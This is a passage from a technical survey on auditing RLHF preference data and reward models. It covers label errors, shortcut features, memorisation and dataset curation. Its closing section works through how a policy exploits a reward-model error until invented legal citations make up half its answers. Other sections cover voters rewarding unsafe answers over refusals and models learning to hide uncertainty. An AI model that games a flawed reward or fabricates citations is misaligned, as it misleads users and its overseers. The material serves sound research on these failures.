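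The method describes differences that recur across a dataset, so it is unlikely to produce a separate feature for a wrong legal deadline in one answer out of 500. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so their results give little information about how well the labels reward correctness. Connectivity is useful alongside this method for judging the pairs against a particular test, though it doesn't show what is missing.

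### What the labels express

The next step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Without the length term, the estimated effect of a feature such as "gives examples" would include the effect of making answers longer. Movva and colleagues convert β into the difference in win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, at the same difference in length.

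Together, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of A winning to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. A reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. The readable features therefore account for about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and a model can still learn whatever accounts for the rest.

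Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, which provides some independent evidence that the features reflect people's reasons. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

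Researchers compared seven datasets by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets could learn conflicting preferences if the prompts showed which setting each applied to. However, some prompts, such as a request for advice about a landlord, may look much the same on Reddit as elsewhere.

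Win rates can also mislead. Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The penalty therefore need not mean that annotators reject environmental values, and 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reversing these labels would be a mistake, because each may be a fair judgement of its pair. But a reward model trained on them might also give low scores to eco-friendly suggestions when someone has asked how to cut their household's emissions. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would be a better remedy.

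HH-RLHF carries a similar risk because a model trained on it could learn to hide its doubts. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers a response's win rate by 14 points, and giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raises it by 7, though the judges may just have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible.

If the records link labels to annotators, the regression can also estimate how much each preference varies between people. The most divisive feature in Community Alignment was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting this one preference to each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by as much as 1.1%. A developer could therefore personalise formatting without personalising political content.

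### Correcting a preference someone has judged to be wrong

On LMArena, refusing the user's request was the feature with the largest effect. Movva and colleagues confirmed that it was strongest in pairs where one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often gave unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the modified dataset.

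The repaired reward model scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9% before the repair, with no measurable loss in areas such as maths and instruction following. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe answers.

Before the labels were swapped, somebody had to decide that the voters were wrong. The regression measures the 31-point penalty for refusals in the same way as the 19-point bonus for headings, lists and bold text, so it can't show which preferences to correct. Few people would defend rewarding help with a crime, but LMArena's labels also carry a 14-point penalty for avoiding sexual descriptions, and whether adults should get them is a policy question. The decision also affects evaluation. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude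 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Recording such decisions as rules makes them easier to challenge. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu (2026) has a language model classify predefined attributes of each prompt and response. Explicit rules turn the attributes into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines the label. A critic who disputes a rule can change it and recompute every label it affects without rerunning the language model. The stored derivation doesn't establish that the model classified the attributes correctly, and Lyu notes that this needs separate checking.

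### Finding records that contradict their neighbours

A list of common features won't reveal an isolated misclick. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for labels that clash with those on similar prompts. For each record, they find the 15 most similar prompts in the dataset. They then measure the probability a language model assigns to the recorded choice, first without any neighbours and then with one neighbour and its label included in the input. A record is suspect if the neighbours make its label much less probable, or if the label was already very improbable without them.

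Song and colleagues scored all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF in about ten hours on a single data-centre GPU. They flagged the 5% with the most extreme scores and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each flagged record with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini marked 32.4% of the flagged records as faulty, compared with 14.9% of records picked at random.

They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model with DPO on several versions of the dataset. Repairing the confirmed errors raised accuracy on the original test set from 68.5% to 69.0%. Deleting all the flagged pairs, including the more than half that Gemini had cleared, gave 68.8%. These gains are small, and each figure comes from one full training run.

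Gemini also found 191 errors among the test-set pairs it checked, but when Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, all three models agreed on only 38 errors. They gave the same verdict on just 48% of pairs, mostly because some needed stronger grounds than others to call a label wrong, so an error count from one AI judge is at best a rough estimate.

Checks for consistency also tend to miss errors that most records share. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of scanned documents whose labels seven annotators spent about two years reviewing. Automatic detection found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels, because the detector had learned the same mistaken conventions from the data. On LMArena, such a check might flag the few voters who preferred a proper refusal. A developer therefore needs the list of features to find shared errors and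 the comparison with neighbours to find isolated ones.

A prompt with no close neighbours can look inconsistent only because its subject is rare, so Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion.

### Comparing and mixing datasets

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, made an early attempt to summarise the quality of preference datasets in a few numbers, so that developers could choose between them. They measured how much a reward model's accuracy rises with more records, how well that accuracy holds up when labels are randomly swapped, and how different the paired responses are. They tested four datasets with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

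Relevance mattered more than size. On RewardBench, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest dataset for safety, outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a dataset report how much the full set improves on a random 10–25% of it. This test is still informative and takes little compute.

Their measure of robustness is harder to interpret. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are swapped, but with 30% swapped, one 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79% of its accuracy. If it had started at 70%, it would have ended at 55%, close to guessing. The other combinations of model and dataset kept 85–95%. A dataset can also be robust without being good. If the longer answer always won, a model would still learn that pattern with many labels swapped, because it is so easy to learn. In *Aligning to Illusions*,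 swapping half the labels, which leaves no information about which response is better, raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 to 0.39.

Shen and colleagues calculated the third number by comparing the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. Training on the less similar pairs often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. The list of features is more useful, because overall similarity doesn't show whether the responses differ in anything the developer cares about.

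More recent work combines the best parts of several datasets. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with DPO on five public datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO (the preference data for Tülu 3), and found that TuluDPO gave the best average results. They also scored every pair with a separate reward model, and its scores matched the recorded label on only 70–80% of pairs in four of the datasets.

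A reward model can disagree with 20–30% of the labels even when far fewer are wrong. Suppose 90% of labels are right, the reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, and errors in the labels are independent of the model's errors. The model and the labels will then agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs raises the share of correct labels to 97%, but 69% of the discarded labels were also correct. The reward model was wrong on the pairs with those correct labels, so they may be the most useful for training.

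Djuhera and colleagues first kept only well-written prompts on which the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a fairly high score. The resulting mixture of 170,000 pairs did slightly better than TuluDPO on average but worse on coding and instruction following. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 49% to 29% and the share of reasoning prompts from 19% to 6%.

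The researchers then restored 17,000 maths and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and raised the average score over 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. Six other models also improved. But the researchers revised the recipe after seeing its benchmark results and tested the new version on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

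### Curating millions of pairs

Two projects at Skywork AI provide the best-known evidence that careful selection can matter more than dataset size. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut 378,000 public pairs to about 80,000, mainly by using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to pick high-scoring responses. The table compares the RewardBench scores of the resulting reward models with those of models trained on a separate public mixture of 700,000 pairs.

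| Training data | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 pairs, separate mixture | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 pairs, before selection | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 pairs, after selection | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the advantage over the largest dataset existed before any filtering, so it came from the choice of sources. The filter added about one point and saved a lot of training.

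Liu and colleagues later learned that roughly 5,000 of their prompts might overlap with RewardBench's. Removing the overlapping pairs raised the scores by about half a point, so the overlap doesn't explain their success. Some overlap remained, and *BiasReducer* (2026) cut the cleaned version from 77,004 usable records to 66,850 to remove overlap with its own benchmarks. Any audit should include this check, since a model can score well on prompts it was trained on without having learned anything general.

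The second project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, gathering 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Simply pooling data did not help. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

In their first stage, people checked a set of pairs, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it against the human-checked ones. For each pair the model judged wrongly or with low confidence, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the pool. Several language models labelled these, guided by similar examples that people had already judged. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

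The second stage needed no further human labels. The researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and used it, together with the best model from the first stage and the AI judges, to screen the remaining data. In all, 26 million pairs passed. They also experimented with reversing the labels of the 14 million discarded pairs and training on those too.

In an early version of the project, they measured the average benchmark score after each round of the first stage.

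| Treatment of the data | At the start | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by AI judges and a reward model only | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage brought almost no improvement, while curated data continued to help. A separate experiment measured the contribution of human annotators. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt would need, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines, AI assistants and other tools. This supports the idea that judges make better choices when they can check what they read.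 Each condition used a different group of pairs, but models trained on those groups before annotation had scored within 0.6 points of one another.

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Including the reversed labels raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average to 88.6. When Liu and colleagues used this model to train a Llama policy, the policy averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when they used their best reward model from the year before.

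### How much more data helps

About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early 16-million-pair version, were enough to beat the previous best open model. The other 98% brought further gains, but far smaller ones per pair. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for such diminishing returns. They prove that the average improvement in true reward is at most

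σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of reward among responses, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence the policy may have from the starting model.

The part involving M arises because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses and, in this simplified model, give no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best suitable response among those compared. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of n responses is on average no more than σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. This limit is 3.7σ for a thousand responses and only 5.3σ for a million.

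Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and training smaller reward models on the labels. A gain proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. By that rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%, and another 500-fold increase adds 22%. Larger datasets also justify slightly more optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons support an increase of about 2.3 in the KL divergence, and optimising much further risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

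The experiment used one consistent judge and 1,000 prompts, so it shows the value of adding more data of the same kind. In Skywork's rounds, by contrast, many of the new pairs resembled ones the current model had got wrong, which may be why the scores kept rising. The benefit of more data may also depend on the kind of judgement. Liu and colleagues cite another project, WorldPM, where more data improved reward models on objective questions but not on subjective ones.

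### Whether a filter passes on its own preferences

When a reward model filters a dataset, its scores determine which labels another model will learn from. If the first model overrates confident answers, the remaining labels may well favour them too heavily.

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a direct answer and a sympathetic one, and judges prefer the direct answer in 600. A reward model trained on similar data has learned that directness usually wins, so its predictions match 90% of the labels that favour directness but only half of those that favour sympathy. Removing the pairs where prediction and label differ leaves 540 that favour directness and 200 that favour sympathy. The judges' preferences have not changed, but directness now wins 73% of the time instead of 60%, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.99.

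Real filters have such biases. ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, so Liu and colleagues had to manually subtract 0.1 from the smaller model's scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that their curated dataset still had noticeable imbalances in superficial features, and found signs that reward models can exaggerate them. Some of a filter's preferences may even come from pretraining rather than from its preference labels, the problem named in the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

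The best way to test a filter is to check its decisions against human judgements. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of pairs whose labels their filter had kept or reversed. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When the researchers filtered with two of their older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%, so two in five reversals would have been mistakes. A filter trained on careful human judgements can therefore be more reliable than the labels it corrects, but developers shouldn't assume that any highly ranked reward model will be.

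High average agreement doesn't ensure that a dataset represents minority preferences, however. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed guidelines may not fully capture these preferences, and that some discarded pairs may have been useful. For some purposes, the disagreements are the most valuable part of the data. To build reward models for cultural minorities, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) keeps the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's labels and drops much of the rest, leaving between a third and a half of the data. This reverses the usual filter, and makes sense only if the developer trusts the minority's labels.

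A developer can check whether filtering has changed the data in unintended ways by running Movva and colleagues' regression before and after. If the win rate of sympathetic answers falls by ten points and nobody intended that, someone should read a sample of the discarded pairs. If their labels are reasonable, the developer can restore the pairs and keep the rest of the filter.

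## Finding which features a trained model took from the data

An audit before training can list the features that predict the labels, but if several predict them equally well, it can't determine which ones a model will use. The model may rely on a shortcut feature, which correlates with being preferred in the dataset but isn't the reason for the preference. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, confidence markers and template-like phrases as common examples.

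### Two features that fit the same labels

Suppose every pair in a dataset of tenants' questions contains one accurate and one inaccurate response. The accurate response is always 100 words longer, and judges always choose it. A simple reward model computes each score as a × accuracy + b × length, where accuracy is 1 or 0 and length is in hundreds of words. The chosen response always scores a + b higher than the rejected one, so any two models with the same a + b have the same loss. The table shows the score gaps for three such models.

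| Comparison | a = 3, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 3 | a = 1.5, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and longer over inaccurate and shorter (all the training pairs) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate and shorter over inaccurate and longer | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Accurate over inaccurate, same length | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Longer over shorter, both accurate | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

More pairs like those in the first row would not separate the three models, but pairs like those in any other row would. The second row gives the clearest test, because a model that relies on accuracy and one that relies on length predict opposite labels. In the last row, judges who don't care about length would split evenly, which would pull b towards zero.

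Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset can't reveal the problem, because the accurate response is also the longer one in those pairs and all three models get every pair right. A shortcut can even raise held-out accuracy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a test that adds the same sycophantic phrase to the start of 80% of the chosen responses in HH-RLHF and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase is added to each response independently, only the chosen response has it in 64% of pairs, and both or neither have it in 32%. A model that preferred responses with the phrase and broke ties at random would be right on 64% + 16% = 80% of held-out pairs. The model that Song and colleagues trained on the original labels scored 68.5%.

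Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, for a simple class of policies, more data from the same source need not remove a shortcut. A policy can learn to rely on a feature because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because differences in it correlate with differences in something judges care about. Not every correlation becomes a shortcut. With unlimited data, a model that could measure accuracy perfectly would give length no weight if judges followed the Bradley–Terry formula, cared only about accuracy, and saw enough pairs in which accuracy and length varied separately. Real models can count words more reliably than they can detect a legal error, so length usually remains somewhat useful as a clue to accuracy.

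Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut feature, with the winner picked at random. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work out which ties help most. If the model's current scores for the two responses differ by m, the correction from training on the tie is proportional to tanh(m/2). The model therefore learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally, and a developer with a limited budget should start with the ties with the largest score gaps.

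They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were correlated with better hotels in the training data and worse ones in the test data. Adding the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% and 59.3% respectively. The researchers knew both shortcuts and could change them without affecting quality. A feature such as a confident tone is much harder to change without affecting quality, because making an answer less confident can also change what it claims.

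### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for shortcuts in models trained on real preferences. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, is the probability a reward model gives to the recorded choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.35, the difference is 0.60, and the model has memorised a choice it could not have predicted from the other records.

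They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They held out whole users at a time so that a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other labels.

To explain the results, they used software and language models to annotate 84 features of each response, including its length, emotional tone, politeness, sycophancy and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and responding models. A small neural network then used all of this to predict how well the reward models did on each pair. It explained 56% of the variation for PRISM pairs seen in training and 52% for unseen ones. For Community Alignment, the figures were 63% and 38%.

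Their first finding is that the models mostly memorised easy pairs. When people strongly preferred one response, training on the pair made the model much more confident in that response, but on unseen pairs a strong preference made little difference to the model's confidence. Part of this result in PRISM may come from the training method, which included a term that encouraged larger score gaps where users' ratings were further apart. However, the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where training had no such term. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would do the opposite, learning general rules for clear cases and memorising close ones. Memorising close cases would help only if their labels were reliable, and many may just record one person's taste.

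The second finding concerns dataset construction. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote each one. The reward models gave higher scores to responses from the models that people liked most overall. They did badly on unseen pairs in which a less popular model had won, and memorised many such pairs when these were in the training data. The score therefore partly reflected which model wrote the response, as it did with pairs from a strong and a weak model.

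A single model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so that clue was missing. The reward models did much worse there on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people like them. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or choice of topics, and treat the recruitment wave as the likely explanation. But education and recruitment wave coincide almost as closely as accuracy and length do in the tenants' example, so the dataset can't show which one explains the worse results.

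Finally, the models may have applied simple patterns too widely. They predicted unseen choices well when people had preferred the longer or more compliant response, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a shorter answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the pairs that models could predict only after training on them often had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. This is weak evidence of a fault, because any model that has correctly learned what people usually prefer will do worse on the exceptions. To show that a model overrates length, researchers would need to change the length of a response and keep the rest the same.

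The models were small and not very accurate, choosing correctly in 63% of unseen PRISM pairs and 69% of unseen Community Alignment pairs. They were trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one, so they probably memorised more than a typical reward model would. A smaller version of the PRISM experiment, using a 3-billion-parameter model, gave closely matching results. Verhoeven and colleagues caution that this does not show how models with more than 10 billion parameters would behave.

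### Conditions for generalising to new prompts

Researchers identified this problem before language models made it prominent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, noisy labels and missing information could each worsen a reward learned from preferences. Agents trained on that reward then behaved in ways that scored well on it but badly on the true reward. Later research focused on response length. In some of the studies that Verhoeven and colleagues review, replacing the reward model with a simple measure of surface features made the resulting chat model only slightly worse.

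*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which preference data would support reliable predictions about new prompts and responses. It adapts a framework from medical research, with each prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the judge's choice as the outcome. The aim is to predict what the judge would have chosen given a different pair.

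Three assumptions are enough to make this possible. The label must record what the judge would choose for that pair. Which pairs a person judges must be unrelated to their preferences (unconfoundedness). Every possible pair must have some chance of appearing (positivity).

No dataset of text can satisfy the last condition, because there are too many possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two others. A limited set of features must determine how people value a response, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. When both hold, a developer can predict how people will judge a new response from their judgements of earlier responses with the same combination. Some of the features describe the prompt, since the right length for a summary is different from the right length for a story.

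Letting people write their own prompts can violate unconfoundedness. Doctors, for example, are more likely to ask technical medical questions and to want technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to score jargon highly whenever a question is technical, even though a patient asking the same question would want plain language. A dataset built from whatever responses a model produces can also leave out some combinations of features. Complete answers tend to be long, so the dataset may contain few that are both complete and brief.

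Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of missing combinations by building training sets from UltraFeedback with different degrees of correlation between truthfulness and instruction following. The true reward gave a quarter of its weight to truthfulness and the rest to instruction following. They tested reward models on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on pairs with a negative correlation.

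| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on the ordinary test, in the middle column, falls by less than two points, so that test barely reveals the problem. Accuracy on the second test, in the last column, falls by almost seven. Shortcuts don't explain all of the difference between the columns. Even with uncorrelated training data, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on the second test, probably because two responses have closer rewards when each is better in one respect. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is the most realistic. With unlimited data, any of the four training sets would be enough to identify the true reward, because even the last contains a few pairs that break the pattern.

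A second experiment removed that possibility. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, some of them simulated. When the training data used only helpfulness labels for ordinary requests and only harmlessness labels for provocative ones, as the original dataset does, all three of their model designs failed on the opposite combinations, with accuracy just below 55%. Including some of the opposite combinations in the training data raised accuracy for every design. The design that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt gained most, but it still failed without any of them. A developer collecting similar data should therefore ask some judges to rate the harmlessness of answers to ordinary requests, and others to rate the helpfulness of answers to provocative ones.

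Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For instance, combining datasets from different settings may help if a shortcut that works in one setting fails in another.

### Where the data leave the choice open

When several sets of weights fit the labels equally well, the starting weights can determine which set training reaches. In the tenants' example, accuracy and length always differ by the same amount, so each step of ordinary gradient descent changes a and b equally, and a − b stays fixed. A model that starts with a = 1 and b = 0 reaches a sum of 3 at a = 2 and b = 1, and ranks a short accurate answer above a long inaccurate one. On the same data, a model that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 ends at a = 1 and b = 2, and ranks the long inaccurate answer higher.

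A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* measures how much of that model's values remain after reward training. The researchers used ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 short prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with those for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

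Models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher, and relationship words lower, than models built on Gemma did. In one case, the same developer had trained two models on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. The difference is relative, since relationship words outnumbered achievement words among the ten highest-scoring answers from both groups. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words showed the same split before any reward training.

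They also trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same data and settings. On 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early on, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Changing the data source made little difference, but about 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both, even with that much data. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method deliberately preserved some of the original models' abilities and may have preserved their values too.

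The 100,000 figure comes from two value dimensions and one-word answers to vague questions, which preference datasets rarely cover, so it is not a general target. Fewer pairs might have more effect if they directly contrasted the two kinds of value, just as a few short accurate answers would settle the tenants' example. What a reward model inherits from its base model is also useful. It can judge a question about tenancy law that no labeller saw only because it learned about law and language beforehand. As a precaution, developers can train reward models from two different base models on the same data and look for responses that they rank differently. Those differences probably depend on something other than the labels, so the responses are good candidates for new comparisons.

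### Testing a trained reward model

The most direct test is to change one feature of a response and see how its score changes. If adding 100 words of repetition to an answer raises its score, the model is rewarding length. Developers often use a language model to make such edits, but it may also correct spelling or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting each response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back.

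Suppose a long answer scores 2.0, a shortened rewrite scores 2.6, and a rewrite of that version back to the original length scores 3.1. Comparing the first two suggests that the reward model scores short answers 0.6 higher. But the last two have both been rewritten, and comparing them suggests that the reward model scores long answers 0.5 higher. The method works if both rewrites introduce similar side effects, so someone should still read a sample of the rewrites to check.

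A developer can also compare a reward model before and after training on a dataset, to distinguish what it learned from that data from what it already had. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for HH-RLHF with two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the score. After training on HH-RLHF, the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74% of pairs, but on 8% of pairs it went from agreeing to disagreeing. Because the regressions show only correlations, Revel and colleagues also rewrote responses to sound more positive, which often increased disagreement with the human labels.

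Another method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict a feature from the reward model's internal activity. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of test to reward models built on Llama 3.1, which averaged about 78–80% across six features, including correctness and verbosity. The Llama 3.1 chat model scored 75% without any reward training. A successful probe therefore shows that the model has information about a feature, which it may have learned in pretraining, but not whether the model's reward score depends on that feature.

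Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on user groups or responding models that were absent from training. With PRISM, a developer could leave all the responses from three of the 21 models out of training and test on pairs that include them. Those pairs may be harder than others, so the developer should also train a second reward model on the same amount of data, including other responses from the three models, and test both reward models on the same pairs. If the second reward model does much better, it was probably using what it had learned about those three models' responses.

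Public benchmarks can contain the same shortcuts as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the right answer. Length and formatting were the main predictors in one of the benchmark's six subsets, and an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the right answer in the safety questions. The search found no such features in the subset on following precise instructions, though there may be some that it could not express.

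A developer can control for style by testing only on pairs whose two responses are similar in length and formatting, or by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and those in which it is shorter. Suppose the better response is longer in 80% of a benchmark's pairs, and a reward model gets 95% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84%, only four points above the 80% it would get by always choosing the longer response. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers its score to 67.5%.

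Correcting one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both problems. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

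Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two starting policies, or to select among their responses, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

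## Checking that the data cover what the trained model will write

Training a policy against a reward model changes which responses the reward model has to score. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the reward model has to be reliable on the responses that optimisation makes more common, as well as on those already labelled.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers to tenants cites an invented statute. These answers have a true reward of −2, and all the others 0. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives those with invented statutes 0.69, which implies that judges prefer them to ordinary answers by 2 to 1.

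If the dataset's responses come from the starting model, only about 0.2% of pairs contain one answer of each kind. The reward model ranks all of these pairs wrongly, but this lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 held-out pairs would contain about two such pairs.

Suppose the developer trains a policy with τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to 0.1. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the weight of the invented statutes by e^(0.69/0.1), or about 1,000. Their share of the policy's answers rises roughly 500-fold.

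| | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers citing an invented statute | 0.1% | 51% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.0007 | 0.35 |
| Average true reward | −0.002 | −1.01 |
| Pairs the reward model ranks wrongly | 0.2% | 50% |

A closer fit to the data gives little protection. If invented statutes initially appeared in one in a million answers instead of one in a thousand, the same mistake would add only a thousandth as much to the reward model's average error. But answers with invented statutes would still make up half of the policy's output if the reward model scored them 1.38 above other answers instead of 0.69. A kind of response with a starting share of p reaches half when its score exceeds the others' by τ · ln((1 − p)/p), which grows slowly as p shrinks. A low average error on the dataset therefore does not guarantee low regret, the gap in true reward between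 the policy and the best one available.

A stronger penalty helps, but it also limits useful changes. With τ at 0.5, the invented statutes would reach only 0.4% of answers, and a useful kind of answer with the same lead in score would also become only about four times as common.

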